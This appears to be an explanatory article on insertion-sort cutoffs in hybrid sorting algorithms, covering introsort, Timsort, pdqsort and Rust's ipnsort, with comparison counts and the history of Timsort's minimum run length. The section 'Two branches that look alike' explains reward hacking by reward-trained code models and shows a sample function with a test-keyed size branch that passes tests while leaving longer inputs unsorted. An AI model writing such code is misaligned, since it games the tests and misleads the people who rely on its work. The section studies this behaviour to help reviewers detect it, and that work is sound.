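# Small-input cutoffs in hybrid sorting algorithms, and how to judge size-specific code written by reward-trained models

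## What a hybrid sort is, and why its branches bear on judging AI-written code

A hybrid sort combines several algorithms and chooses between them while it runs. Most standard-library sort functions are hybrids. The usual sorts in Python, Java, C++, Go, Rust and .NET use one method for long lists and another for short ones, and several switch to a third for inputs that make the usual one slow. The choice depends on a few simple conditions, such as "if the piece has at most 16 elements, use insertion sort". Such a condition is called a cutoff, and the number in it is the threshold. Similar conditions also appear in code by AI systems that learned to program by passing automatic tests, but there the number may have a quite different origin.

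### Comparison sorting and O notation

The algorithms in these libraries are mostly comparison sorts, which gain information about the order of a list only by comparing two elements at a time. A list of n elements can be in any of n! orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two outcomes, so it can at best halve the number of orders still possible. A comparison sort must therefore average at least log2(n!) comparisons over all orders. Tim Peters, who wrote Python's sort, compared it with this lower bound in his design notes for CPython, the standard implementation of the language. For 1,048,576 elements in random order, the bound is 19,458,756 comparisons, and his sort needed 19,606,028, less than one per cent more. The bound applies to the average, so an orderly input can need far fewer comparisons. His sort needed 1,048,575 for a list of the same length that was already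 in order.

O notation describes how an algorithm's running time grows with the input size n. An algorithm takes O(n²) time if, for all large enough n, its running time stays below some fixed multiple of n². For a million elements, n² is a trillion, while n log2 n is about twenty million, so on long lists the difference between O(n²) and O(n log n) usually matters far more than the fixed multiples. But those multiples can vary widely, so two O(n log n) algorithms may differ several times over in speed, and an O(n²) algorithm may be faster than either while n is small. Hybrid sorts take advantage of this by switching to a different algorithm for small inputs.

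### The four basic algorithms

Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right and moves each element back past the larger ones before it, much as people arrange a hand of cards. On a sorted list it makes one comparison per element, which is O(n). On a randomly ordered list each element passes half of those before it on average, for a total of about n²/4 moves. On a reversed list each element passes all of those before it. The average and worst cases are therefore both O(n²), but the worst case for 16 elements is only 120 moves. Kansas State University's *Hybrid Sorting Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, ranks insertion sort ahead of the other three on small data sets.

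Quicksort picks one element as the pivot, partitions the list by moving smaller elements to the pivot's left and larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. If the pivots split the pieces fairly evenly, there are about log2 n levels of splitting with about n steps of work on each, so the sort takes O(n log n) time, which is also the average. If every pivot is among the smallest or largest elements in its piece, there are about n levels and the sort takes O(n²) time. This happens on an already sorted list if the pivot is always the first element, which is the simplest rule. David Musser's *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* (1997) describes the usual remedy, using the median of the first, middle and last elements, and then constructs lists on which that also takes O(n²) time.

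Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front elements. It halves the list whatever order the input is in, so it takes O(n log n) time both on average and in the worst case. Merging needs extra memory, though. Python's sort, a form of merge sort, can need temporary space for half the list.

Heapsort first arranges the list as a heap, a binary tree stored in the list itself in which no element is larger than its parent, so the largest element is at the top. The algorithm swaps that element to the end, repairs the tree along a single path of at most log2 n steps, and repeats with the remaining elements. This takes O(n log n) time on average and at worst, with almost no extra memory, but it is slow. According to the abstract of Musser's *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, heapsort is 2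 to 5 times slower than quicksort on average. Musser's counts show that it makes fewer comparisons than quicksort but is slower because it moves elements more often and does far more arithmetic on positions. In *Pattern-defeating Quicksort*, Orson Peters (2021) found heapsort roughly twice as slow as quicksort on shuffled data.

### Introsort, Timsort and pdqsort

Quicksort is fast on nearly every input and terrible on a few, heapsort is never terrible and seldom fast, and insertion sort is good only when there is little to do. Musser's introsort (short for introspective sort) joins the three. In outline, for a non-empty list A:

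```
introsort(A):
    sort_piece(A, 0, length(A), 2 * floor(log2(length(A))))

sort_piece(A, lo, hi, depth):
    if hi - lo <= 16:                  # BRANCH ON SIZE: the cutoff
        insertion_sort(A, lo, hi)
    else if depth == 0:                # BRANCH ON REMAINING DEPTH
        heapsort(A, lo, hi)
    else:
        p = partition(A, lo, hi)       # an ordinary quicksort step
        sort_piece(A, lo, p, depth - 1)
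        sort_piece(A, p, hi, depth - 1)
```

The branch on size sends short pieces to the base case, here insertion sort. The code below that branch is the general path. The branch on remaining depth is the heapsort fallback. The starting value of `depth` is the depth limit, the number of nested partitionings introsort allows before it switches from quicksort to heapsort.

For a list of 1,000 elements, the depth limit is 18. If every partition splits its piece evenly, six nested steps bring the pieces down to 15 or 16 elements, and insertion sort finishes them with twelve levels of depth to spare. If each partition instead cuts off only two elements, one piece still has 964 elements after 18 steps, when `depth` reaches zero and heapsort takes over. Musser's own version leaves the short pieces unsorted and runs insertion sort once over the whole list at the end. According to the Kansas State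 chapter, sorting each short piece immediately, as above, tends to be faster on modern hardware.

According to RPI's *Generic Algorithms*, a page from Musser's university, Silicon Graphics adopted introsort for its version of the C++ library, from which it passed to GNU C++. The C++ standard does not require introsort for `std::sort`, but the tutorial site Kirupa describes it as a common implementation, and as the method behind `Array.Sort` in .NET 9.

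Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, is a merge sort that finds runs (stretches of the list already in order), extends the short ones with insertion sort, and merges them. Python still uses it, but since version 3.11 has chosen the merge order by a newer rule called powersort, as Real Python notes. Java uses a version of Timsort for arrays of objects, and so does V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. AlgoMaster's *Tim Sort*, updated in June 2026, also lists Android's library and Swift as using it.

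Pdqsort, or pattern-defeating quicksort, is Orson Peters's refinement of introsort. It counts badly unbalanced partitions instead of depth, and after each one it swaps a few elements to break up the pattern that caused it. Go has used pdqsort since version 1.19, according to Ecosyste.ms' *pdqsort*, which includes the notes of an earlier Go package for the algorithm. Go (2022) has both of introsort's branches, using insertion sort for pieces of up to 12 elements and switching to heapsort when a counter reaches zero. Rust also used an adaptation of pdqsort, but has since replaced it with ipnsort, by Lukas Bergdoll and Orson Peters, which uses insertion sort for lists of up to 20 elements, according to Rust's *core/slice/sort/unstable/mod.rs*. For sorting that must keep equal elements in their original order, Rust uses driftsort, a hybrid of merge sort and quicksort.

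### What a sort promises its callers

To sort anything more complicated than numbers, a caller usually supplies a comparator, a function that takes two elements and returns which comes first. In JavaScript, according to V8's engineers, a consistent comparator returns a negative number if the first value is smaller, zero if the two are equal and a positive number if the first is larger. Consistency matters because a sort uses earlier comparisons to skip later ones. If a comes before b and b before c, the routine may never compare a with c. A comparator that ranks rock, paper and scissors by which beats which breaks that inference, so no ordering of the three is correct. The formal requirement is called a strict weak ordering: no element precedes itself, and both precedence and ties are transitive.

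A stable sort leaves elements that compare equal in their original order. Mathias Bynens' *Array.prototype.sort stability*, a web page that tests the reader's browser, has the browser sort an alphabetical list of dogs by rating. If the sort is stable, dogs with the same rating stay in alphabetical order. An unstable sort may shuffle them, even though the ratings will still be in order. Merge sort is stable if it takes the element from the left half on a tie. Quicksort and heapsort move elements over long distances and are generally not stable, and the same is true of introsort and pdqsort, which use both. V8 replaced its quicksort with Timsort partly to make its sort stable, which was among the oldest requests in its bug tracker.

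A routine's contract is what it guarantees its callers and what it requires of them. The core guarantee of a sort is that, given a consistent comparator, the output contains the same elements as the input, in order. According to Bergdoll and Peters's (2024) design document, ipnsort guarantees correct order only for comparators that are strict weak orderings, but guarantees memory safety for any comparator. In C++ the contract also covers running time. Musser explains that the library's original specification required O(n log n) only on average, because a worst-case bound would have excluded quicksort, and he argued that introsort made it practical to require the worst-case bound.

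Contracts generally don't specify the algorithm. Java's *Class Arrays* separates its specification from its descriptions of the implementation and allows implementors to substitute other algorithms that meet the specification. For example, the documentation for version 23, which Apidia reproduces, says the sort for arrays of objects must be stable but need not be a merge sort. The maintainers may therefore add a cutoff, change its threshold from 16 to 20 or remove it, and callers who rely only on the contract don't have to change their code.

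### Two branches that look alike

Many of the AI systems that now write code are reward-trained models, meaning they have gone through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces an attempt, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually records whether the attempt passes a set of tests, and sometimes how fast it runs. Tests check only a sample of the inputs that a function's contract covers. A sort function must handle every list, but its test suite might hold only a dozen, and code that sorts only those dozen earns the same score as code that sorts everything. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It need not be intentional, since the training procedure reinforces whatever scores well.

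The crudest case is a function that compares its input with the lists in the tests and returns stored answers, which anyone reading the code will notice. Conditions on size are harder to judge, because good libraries contain many of them and their maintainers keep adding more. A June 2026 entry in CPython's *Commit graph* records a fix to the code that puts Unicode combining marks, such as accents, into a standard order. The old code always used insertion sort, so an attacker could stall a program with a specially made string. The new code keeps insertion sort for runs of fewer than 20 marks and uses counting sort, which takes O(n) time, for longer ones. In Java, OpenJDK's *Dual-Pivot Quicksort improvements (Radix sort)*, a proposal still under review in November 2025, would set a cutoff at 51 elements for byte arrays.

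So a reviewer who finds "if n is at most 20, do something else" in a model's code has seen the like before, in places worth imitating. Here is the cutoff from Rust's library, simplified and put into Python's notation:

```
def sort(a):
    if len(a) <= 20:
        insertion_sort(a)
    else:
        ipnsort(a)
```

And here is a function that a model might produce if the longest list in its tests had 20 elements:

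```
def sort(a):
    if len(a) <= 20:
        insertion_sort(a)
    else:
        partition(a)
```

Both functions pass every test and have the same condition, threshold and correct base case. On a list of 21 elements, the function with `partition` performs only one quicksort step, which puts the smaller elements before the larger ones, so the result is almost always out of order. The condition in both functions is a size-keyed branch, one that depends only on the size of the input. In the faulty function it is also a test-keyed branch, one that picks out the inputs the tests happen to use, but a reader can't tell this from the condition alone.

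The missing work here is one line below the condition, where a careful reader would catch it. The same reader could easily miss a fault in the partitioning code of a general path several hundred lines long. Asking whether the author fitted the code to inputs seen beforehand is not enough either, because Rust's maintainers did that too. Their function starts with a branch, left out above, that returns immediately when the list has fewer than two elements. According to the comment beside it, they added the branch because they had instrumented the standard library and found that over 90 per cent of the sort calls made by Rust's own compiler were on lists of that size.

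## Why insertion sort takes over on small arrays

Introsort, Timsort and pdqsort all use insertion sort on short pieces, despite its O(n²) running time. Counting the work exactly shows where insertion sort does less of it, and how many operations a cutoff adds on a long list.

### Counting comparisons

This is insertion sort for the piece of A that runs from position lo up to, but not including, hi:

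```
insertion_sort(A, lo, hi):
    for i = lo + 1 to hi - 1:
        v = A[i]                          # lift the next element out
        j = i
        while j > lo and v < A[j - 1]:    # bounds check, then comparison
            A[j] = A[j - 1]               # shift the larger element right
            j = j - 1
        A[j] = v
```

Each comparison that finds v smaller leads to one shift, and each shift removes one inversion, a pair of elements in the wrong order. A random order has n(n − 1)/4 inversions on average, and so needs that many shifts. Most insertions also make one last comparison, which finds v no smaller than its neighbour and ends the scan. The exception is an element smaller than everything before it, which reaches the start of the piece and stops at the bounds check. The i-th element is the smallest of the first i with probability 1/i. Adding up 1 − 1/i over all the elements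 gives n − H_n, where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The average number of comparisons is therefore

n(n − 1)/4 + n − H_n

which Hartmann (2015), in *A numerical analysis of Quicksort*, writes as n(n + 3)/4 − H_n. For 16 elements it comes to 60 + 16 − 3.4, or 72.6.

The number of comparisons quicksort makes depends on its partitioning loop. The loop that Sedgewick (1977) analysed in *The Analysis of Quicksort Programs* makes n + 1 comparisons to partition n elements, and with no cutoff the sort averages (n + 1)(2H_{n+1} − 8/3) comparisons. A loop that compares each other element with the pivot only once makes n − 1 comparisons, the minimum, and reduces the average to 2(n + 1)H_n − 4n.

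| Elements | Insertion sort | Quicksort, n + 1 per partition | Quicksort, n − 1 per partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 19.3 | 26.9 | 16.9 |
| 16 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 50.9 |
| 32 | 275.9 | 181.9 | 139.9 |
| 64 | 1,067.3 | 445.4 | 360.7 |

Insertion sort makes fewer comparisons than Sedgewick's loop on arrays of up to 15 elements. It makes the same number as the tightest loop for two or three elements, and more from four onwards. So comparisons alone cannot justify the thresholds of 12, 16 and 20 in today's libraries.

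### What the comparison count leaves out

Sedgewick also calculated how long the other operations take, using a machine model from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* in which an instruction takes two time units if it accesses memory and one if it doesn't. In his program, a comparison during partitioning takes 4 units and an exchange takes 11. Each partitioning step takes a further 24 units to choose the pivot, set up the two scanning positions and decide what to sort next, whether the piece has ten thousand elements or two. Insertion sort has almost no such fixed overhead. It takes 8 units per shift, including the comparison, and a few more per element.

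With these weights, a quicksort that partitions all the way down to single elements takes about 257 units for 8 elements, and insertion sort takes 178. The two are about equal at 16 elements (631 against 624), and at 32 quicksort is faster, with 1,500 against 2,286. Sedgewick's best threshold was lower, at 9, because at 16 elements a hybrid can beat both by partitioning once and using insertion sort on the two parts.

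The fixed overhead matters because a recursive sort spends so many of its steps on tiny pieces. By Sedgewick's formulas, a quicksort of 10,000 random elements partitions about 6,700 times without a cutoff and about 1,800 times with his threshold. He calculated that leaving out the cutoff makes the program 18 per cent slower on 1,000 elements and 14 per cent slower on 10,000. The percentage shrinks as the list grows because the cutoff saves a fixed amount of time per element, while the total time per element rises with log n.

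The model dates from the 1970s and leaves out some delays in modern processors, including those from branch misprediction. A modern processor predicts how each condition will turn out and starts on the instructions that would follow. When the prediction is wrong, it discards that work and typically loses more than ten cycles. According to *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2019), any element of a random list has a 50 per cent chance of being greater than any other. With a pivot near the middle value of its piece, each comparison in the partitioning loop is about equally likely to go either way, so good pivots make quicksort's branches harder to predict. The inner loop of insertion sort mostly continues and then stops once, so a processor that always predicts "continue" is wrong about once per insertion, or 15 times for 16 elements. The tightest quicksort makes 51 comparisons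 on those elements, and if the processor is wrong on four in ten, it makes about 20 wrong predictions, not counting those at the ends of loops.

This advantage is smaller where the general path avoids such branches. *BlockQuicksort* (2016) describes a partitioning loop that compares a block of elements with the pivot, records the positions of those on the wrong side, and then swaps them without branching on each result. With blocks of B elements and median-of-three pivots, it causes fewer than (8/B) n log n wrong guesses plus a linear term, part of which comes from the final insertion sort. With the blocks of 64 that Peters uses in pdqsort, the first term is at most 2.5 wrong guesses per element for a list of a million. Insertion sort's one wrong guess per element adds substantially to that, so faster partitioning makes the base case a larger share of the running time.

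Memory locality makes the quadratic part of insertion sort fast, since the 60 shifts all go to the next position in memory. Sixteen eight-byte numbers take up only 128 bytes, which is two or three cache lines (the blocks in which a processor fetches memory), so they will be in the fastest cache under quicksort or any other algorithm. Peters tried sorting networks as the base case of pdqsort and could not beat insertion sort with them. He conjectured, but did not test, that insertion sort's short code leaves more of the cache free for everything else.

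*Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) timed textbook implementations of the usual sorting algorithms on small inputs, averaging over 100 million random runs, and insertion sort was clearly the fastest. The C library's quicksort came last, but unlike the others, it had to call a function for every comparison. More generally, Bingmann et al. (2020) point out that comparison counts, even exact ones, cannot predict speed on real hardware.

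### The cost of a sort with threshold k

Suppose a sort halves a list of n elements until the pieces have k elements each, and then uses insertion sort. The halving takes log2(n/k) levels with about n steps of work on each, or n log2(n/k) in total. It leaves n/k pieces. Insertion sort needs at most about k² steps for each piece, and n/k times k² is nk. The whole sort therefore takes

O(nk + n log(n/k))

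Quicksort does not split its pieces exactly in half, but the first term still holds when they are uneven. Insertion sort takes at most about s² steps on a piece of s ≤ k elements, which is at most sk, and the pieces together have at most n elements, so the total is at most about nk. For the second term, Sedgewick's analysis shows that partitioning with threshold M makes exactly (n + 1)(2H_{n+1} − 2H_{M+2} + 1) comparisons on average. Since H_m grows like the natural logarithm of m, that is roughly 2n ln(n/M) plus a multiple of n.

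If k is fixed, nk is a fixed multiple of n, and log(n/k) is less than log n, so the total is O(n log n). The bound is the same for thresholds of 16 and 1,000, even though insertion sort makes about 250 comparisons per element with the larger threshold. O notation can show that a cutoff is harmless for long lists, but not whether the threshold is a good one. If the threshold grows with the list, the bound may not hold. It holds if k is log2 n, but k = √n gives n^1.5, and switching to insertion sort at a tenth of the list's length takes O(n²) time.

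### A worked example

A merge sort of 1,048,576 (2^20) elements with a threshold of 16 goes through 16 levels of halving, which produce 65,536 pieces of 16 elements using 65,535 splits. Without the cutoff, it would continue for four more levels, down to single elements, and split 1,048,575 times in total. The cutoff therefore avoids 983,040 splits, which is 15 for each piece and nearly 94 per cent of the total. Each of those splits would have required two function calls, the setup for a merge, and a loop that checks for the end of both halves.

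In exchange, the sort makes more comparisons. Merging two sorted halves of m random elements each takes 2m − 2m/(m + 1) comparisons on average, so sorting 16 elements by merging takes 8 + 10.7 + 12.8 + 14.2, or about 45.7, compared with 72.6 for insertion sort.

| | Per piece of 16 | All 65,536 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Splits avoided | 15 | 983,040 |
| Comparisons saved by not merging | 45.7 | 2.99 million |
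| Comparisons spent on insertion sort | 72.6 | 4.76 million |
| Extra comparisons | 26.9 | 1.76 million |

The full merge sort would average about 19.6 million comparisons, so the cutoff adds 9 per cent. It adds little data movement. Insertion sort makes 60 shifts per piece, besides lifting each element out and putting it back, while four levels of merging write 64 elements. The cutoff makes 1.8 extra comparisons for each split it avoids. When comparing two integers takes a cycle or so, and a function call with its merge set-up takes several times that, the cutoff easily saves time. It may well be slower when each comparison runs a slow function supplied by the caller.

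### How the cutoff became standard

C. A. R. Hoare, who published quicksort in 1961–62, recommended sorting segments of fewer than three or four items with a program written for that purpose. Hartmann traces what followed. In 1962 Hillmore noted that treating two elements as a special case made quicksort faster. Hibbard proposed Shellsort for somewhat larger segments. Shellsort runs insertion sort over widely spaced elements and then narrows the spacing. Singleton's 1969 program replaced Shellsort with plain insertion sort, which has been the usual choice since.

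Later work builds on Knuth's analysis of insertion sort. That analysis assumes at least two elements, so *Average Case and Distributional Analysis of Dual-Pivot Quicksort* (2013) had to extend it to pieces with zero or one element, which quicksort also passes to its base case. After Knuth, Sedgewick worked out exact running times for quicksort with a cutoff, starting with his 1975 Stanford thesis, published as the book *Quicksort* (1980). In *Engineering a Sort Function* (1993), Bentley and McIlroy presented a new sort for the C library with better pivot sampling and partitioning. That sort also uses insertion sort on small pieces, according to *Triple State QuickSort, A replacement for the C/C++ library qsort* (2015).

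### Sorting each piece at once, or all of them at the end

A hybrid quicksort can run insertion sort inside the recursion, so that each short piece is in order before the sort moves on. Alternatively, it can leave short pieces unsorted and run insertion sort once over the whole list after partitioning has finished, as Sedgewick (1978) recommended in *Implementing Quicksort Programs*.

A single insertion sort pass over the entire list at the end makes exactly the shifts that separate calls on each piece would have made, so it doesn't take quadratic time. Partitioning has already ensured that nothing in one piece is greater than anything in the next, so no element has to leave its piece. The single pass makes a few more comparisons, because an element that is the smallest so far in its piece must also be compared with the last element of the piece before. In the example of 65,536 pieces, the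 total number of comparisons rises from 4.76 million to about 4.98 million.

The final pass saves 65,536 calls to insertion sort. In Sedgewick's program it also saved work on the stack, where a non-recursive quicksort stores the pieces it will partition later. Short pieces never go on the stack, and a longer piece goes on it only when a partition leaves two pieces that both need further partitioning. With his threshold of 9, that happens in only about one partition in four.

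According to *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond*, the first C++ library's quicksort stopped at pieces of fewer than 16 elements and likewise finished with a single insertion sort pass, and the GNU C library's qsort also uses a single final pass.

The drawback is that the final pass goes through memory a second time. A short piece is in the processor's cache just after partitioning, but in a long list, other data has replaced it by the time the final pass reaches it. In 1978, Sedgewick advised sorting small pieces as they come up on machines that move memory to and from disk in pages, because the final scan would cause needless page faults. Two decades later, Musser compared the two variants and noted that the final pass can double the number of cache misses. Yet in his experiments, calling insertion sort on each piece was almost never faster, and it was considerably slower on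 C++'s deque, which stores its elements in separate blocks. He kept the single pass but suggested reconsidering the choice as the time penalty for cache misses grew. The newer advice to sort each piece immediately fits that suggestion.

A final insertion sort over the whole list can hide faults in the partitioning code, because it is a complete sort by itself. If partitioning leaves some elements on the wrong side of the pivot, the final pass will still put them in order, only more slowly, as long as its bounds check is in place. A routine that partitioned once and then ran the final pass would return correct output for every list, in O(n²) time. Tests that look only at the output would never find the fault, but a timing test on a long list would find it at once. If the routine sorts each piece separately instead, an element on the wrong side of the pivot stays there and the output is visibly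 wrong.

### Unguarded insertion sort

The inner loop of insertion sort tests two conditions each time round: whether j is still greater than lo, and whether v is smaller than its left neighbour. The first is the bounds check, and without it the loop could run off the front of the list. On most pieces inside a quicksort it does nothing useful. Every piece except the leftmost has an element directly to its left, and as Peters proves for pdqsort, that element was the pivot of an earlier partition. Nothing in the piece is smaller than that pivot, so a scan that reaches it will stop there even with no bounds check. An element that ends a loop in this way is a sentinel, and insertion sort without the check usually goes by the name of unguarded insertion sort. The loop condition shrinks to:

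```
        while v < A[j - 1]:
```

For a random piece of 16 elements, the guarded loop makes 75 bounds tests and 72.6 comparisons on average. The unguarded loop makes 75 comparisons and no bounds tests, because an element that belongs at the front must be compared with the sentinel. Peters measured a gain of 5 to 15 per cent when sorting small integers, and cites it as a case where extra comparisons make a sort faster. The gain should shrink for elements that are slow to compare, because bounds tests then take up a trivial part of the running time. The unguarded loop also requires a second copy of the function, since a single function that tested a flag at each step to choose between the loops would replace the bounds test with another test.

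The sentinel can also go on the right. Sedgewick's insertion sort works from the end of the list towards the front, so he placed a value at least as large as any element in an extra slot after the last one. He also gave the guarded alternative, which he judged to be only slightly slower. A final pass from left to right needs no extra slot. If the pieces have at most 16 elements, the smallest element of the whole list is among the first 16, so a guarded sort of those 16 moves it to the front, where it serves as the sentinel for the rest.

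Without the bounds check, the base case needs an element immediately before the piece, called the sentinel, and no element of the piece may compare as smaller than it. The leftmost piece has no sentinel, so the general path must call the version with the bounds check there. The comparison condition depends on the caller's comparator being consistent. With a faulty comparator, the loop can run past the sentinel and out of the list, which has crashed real programs.

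### Binary insertion sort

In the example above, the cutoff added 1.8 comparisons for each split it avoided, which would not be worthwhile in Python. Python's lists hold pointers to objects, so moving an element only requires copying one pointer. Comparing two elements can require looking up both types, checking whether either needs converting, finding the right comparison code and calling it. According to CPython's design notes, comparisons are "extraordinarily expensive compared to moving data". CPython's sort therefore uses binary insertion sort as its base case, which finds the place for each new element by binary search in the sorted part and then shifts the larger elements along as usual.

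Inserting an element among k − 1 sorted ones by binary search takes log2 k comparisons, rounded up, or one fewer. Sorting 16 elements this way takes 45.0 comparisons on average, against 72.6 for plain insertion sort. Merging takes 45.7, so a merge sort can use binary insertion on 16-element pieces instead of splitting them further, without making extra comparisons on average. The 45.0 is also within one comparison of the theoretical minimum, log2(16!), which is 44.3. At 64 elements, the longest piece that CPython sorts this way, the averages are 299 for binary insertion and 1,067 for plain insertion. For long lists, *QuickXsort* (2018) proves that binary insertion averages about n log2 n − 1.386n comparisons, where the theoretical minimum is about n log2 n − 1.443n.

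Binary insertion sort does as many shifts as plain insertion sort, n(n − 1)/4 on average, or about 1,000 for 64 elements. It is still O(n²) and makes sense only on short pieces. According to the design notes, it is worth using in CPython because the comparisons it saves at these lengths would take far more time than the copying, although textbooks usually say it isn't worth the trouble.

How far that holds depends on how long a comparison takes, and some comparisons in CPython are now faster. CPython scans a list before sorting it, and if all the elements have the same type, it can often use a fast comparison made for that type. According to the notes to CPython's *Rewrite binarysort()*, a later revision of the base case, plain insertion sort is now competitive and even slightly faster for very fast comparisons, such as those between floating-point numbers, although it makes many more of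 them. Its branches are easy to predict, whereas the branch at each step of a binary search on random data is almost unpredictable. Plain insertion also needs just one comparison for an element that is already in place, while binary insertion needs about five once the sorted part has more than thirty elements.

According to the comments in the new code, binary insertion is slowest in practice on random input, although reversed input makes it move about twice as much data. With at most 64 elements, all the pointers fit in a small part of the fastest cache, and the amount of copying hardly seems to matter. If so, removing the unpredictable branch from the search should make it faster. The revision includes a branch-free version, but it was not consistently faster, and the reason is unclear according to the commit message. Both the branch-free search and a plain insertion sort remain in the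 source file, disabled, for later experiments.

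## How the threshold is chosen: Timsort's minimum run length and other tuned constants

Quicksort-based libraries typically use insertion sort on pieces of at most 12 to 20 elements, while CPython's Timsort uses binary insertion sort on up to 64. Tim Peters explains how he chose this limit in CPython's design notes, listsort.txt, which also describe a mistake that his benchmark could not have revealed.

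### Runs, extended runs and merges

Introsort cuts a list down until the pieces are short, whereas Timsort builds up from short pieces. It goes through the list once from left to right, turns it into a series of runs, and merges neighbouring runs as it goes. In outline:

```
timsort(A):
    start = 0
    while start < length(A):
        run = natural run beginning at start    # reversed if descending
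        m = minimum run length                  # depends on length(A)
        if run has fewer than m elements:
            extend it to m elements by binary insertion sort
        merge earlier runs if the merge order calls for it
        start = end of run
    merge the runs that remain
```

A natural run, one already present in the list, may be ascending or descending. In the list [3, 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 0], Timsort finds the descending run 3, 2, 1 and reverses it to 1, 2, 3. The next elements, 3, 4, 5, extend the run to six elements, so only the 0 needs inserting. Reversing a stretch that contains equal elements would swap their order and make the sort unstable, so for a long time a descending run had to be strictly decreasing. The current code allows ties by reversing each group of equal elements as it finds them, so that reversing the whole run restores their original order.

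In random data, natural runs seldom have more than a few elements, so Timsort extends nearly every run by insertion to exactly the minimum length. An already sorted list is a single run, so Timsort does no insertions or merges.

For a list of fewer than 64 elements, the minimum run length is the length of the list, so binary insertion sort completes the sort without any merging. For longer lists, the minimum is between 32 and 64, depending on the list's length.

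Since 2021 CPython has used powersort, by Ian Munro and Sebastian Wild, to decide which neighbouring runs to merge and when. Powersort gives each boundary between two runs a depth in an ideal merge tree. The boundary nearest the middle of the list has depth 1, those nearest the quarter points have depth 2, and so on. When a new run arrives, powersort merges the earlier runs whose boundaries are deeper than the newest boundary. With four equal runs the depths are 2, 1 and 2, so it merges the first pair, then the second pair, and then the two results. In the commit message for the switch, *Switch to Munro & Wild "powersort" merge strategy*, Peters (2021) called the new order "provably near-optimal" and his own earlier one ad hoc.

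### Why 16, 32, 64 and 128 did equally well

Peters tested minimum run lengths on random lists whose lengths were powers of two. Minimums of 16, 32, 64 and 128 worked about equally well. The sort was clearly slower at 8, because of the extra function calls, and at 256, because the insertion sort moved more data. He chose 32, near the low end, so that Timsort could use shorter natural runs. With a minimum of 32, a natural run of 40 elements goes straight to merging, whereas with a minimum of 128, Timsort would first have to insert another 88 elements.

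A rough cost model shows why the range is so wide. Binary insertion and merging make nearly the same number of comparisons, so they can be left out. With a minimum run length of m, insertion shifts each element about m/4 places on average, and each element then goes through about log2(n/m) merges. If shifting an element one place takes time a, and taking it through one merge takes time b, the time per element is about

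a·m/4 + b·log2(n/m)

Longer runs mean more shifting and fewer merges. Their combined time is smallest when m = 4b/(a ln 2), or about 5.8 b/a. At twice that length the time per element is 0.44b higher, and at half that length it is 0.28b higher, whatever a and b are. In a list of 1,048,576 elements with runs of 32, each element goes through 15 merges. A minimum run length that is wrong by a factor of two therefore adds less than 3 per cent to the time, and the percentage is smaller if comparison time is included.

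The model leaves out the fixed time needed to set up each merge. That time matters more with runs of 8 elements, which require four times as many merges as runs of 32. With runs of 256, each element moves past about 64 others on average.

When the optimum is this flat, the exact number is unimportant. A maintainer who replaced 32 with 40 because of a 1 per cent timing difference would probably be responding to noise or to the behaviour of one machine. The case for 32 over 8 or 256 is much stronger, because both gave clearly worse results in tests.

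### A constant that fitted the benchmark

Peters's timing script, sortperf.py, tried only power-of-two lengths. His published results cover lengths from 32,768 to 1,048,576. Splitting an array of any of these lengths into runs of 32 elements gives a number of runs that is also a power of two, so the runs merge in equal pairs until one remains, which is the most efficient way to merge random data. A fixed minimum of 32 therefore looked ideal, and according to the notes it took a long time to notice that it was not a good choice in general.

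The notes' example is a random list of 2,112 elements, which gives 66 runs of 32. Timsort's original merge order combined the first 64 runs into one run of 2,048 elements and the other two into one of 64. The last merge then copied about 2,000 elements to put 64 in place. With a minimum run length of 33, the same list gives 64 runs and all the merges are balanced. The table counts each element once for every merge it goes through.

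| Merging 2,112 random elements | 66 runs of 32 | 64 runs of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 runs into one | 6 × 2,048 = 12,288 | 6 × 2,112 = 12,672 |
| Last two runs into one | 64 | none |
| Final merge | 2,112 | none |
| Total | 14,464 | 12,672 |

The fixed minimum run length of 32 adds 14 per cent to the merging work. Timsort has a shortcut that saves comparisons when one run is much longer than the other, but it doesn't remove the copying.

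With a minimum run length of 32, Timsort sorted lists of every length correctly, including those of 2,112 elements, so a test that checked only the output could not have distinguished 32 from 33. But the constant was fitted to the benchmark, since it was best at the lengths the script tried and worse at others. Finding the fault required measuring time, comparisons or copying at a length outside the benchmark. The harm was limited, because a badly chosen minimum run length only makes the sort somewhat slower.

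Peters had found the problem by 31 July 2002, when he committed the first edition of the notes under the username tim_one. That edition, *python/dist/src/Objects listsort.txt,NONE,1.1* (tim_one, 2002), gives both the 2,112 example and a remedy, which is to take the first six binary digits of n and add 1 if any of the remaining digits is 1. In binary, 2,112 is 100001000000. The first six digits make 33 and the rest are zeros, so the minimum run length is 33. With this rule, the number of runs is either a power of two or somewhat below a power of two, so a tiny group of runs never remains for the last merge.

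### Pochmann's scheme

The 2002 rule avoided the worst final merges but left some poor ones. For 315 elements it gives a minimum of 40, which produces seven runs of 40 and one of 35. For 32,769 elements, one more than 2^15, it gives 33, which divides the list into 993 runs instead of 1,024.

In 2025 Stefan Pochmann found a better method, which lets the minimum vary slightly from one run to the next. It halves the length of the list until the result is below 64. For a list of 315 elements, three halvings give 39.375, so the list should have eight runs averaging 39.375 elements. A run must have a whole number of elements, so the method rounds down and carries the fraction over to the next run.

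| Run | Carried over + 39.375 | Length of run | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.375 | 39 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 39.750 | 39 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 40.125 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 39.500 | 39 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 39.875 | 39 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 40.250 | 40 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 39.625 | 39 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 40.000 | 40 | 0 |

Merging these in pairs gives runs of 78, 79, 79 and 79, then 157 and 158, then 315. The two runs in a merge never differ by more than one element, because the first i runs together contain i × 39.375 elements, rounded down. Two neighbouring runs would hold 78.75 elements without rounding, so they can only hold 78 or 79. The same argument applies at each later level of merging, and to any length of list.

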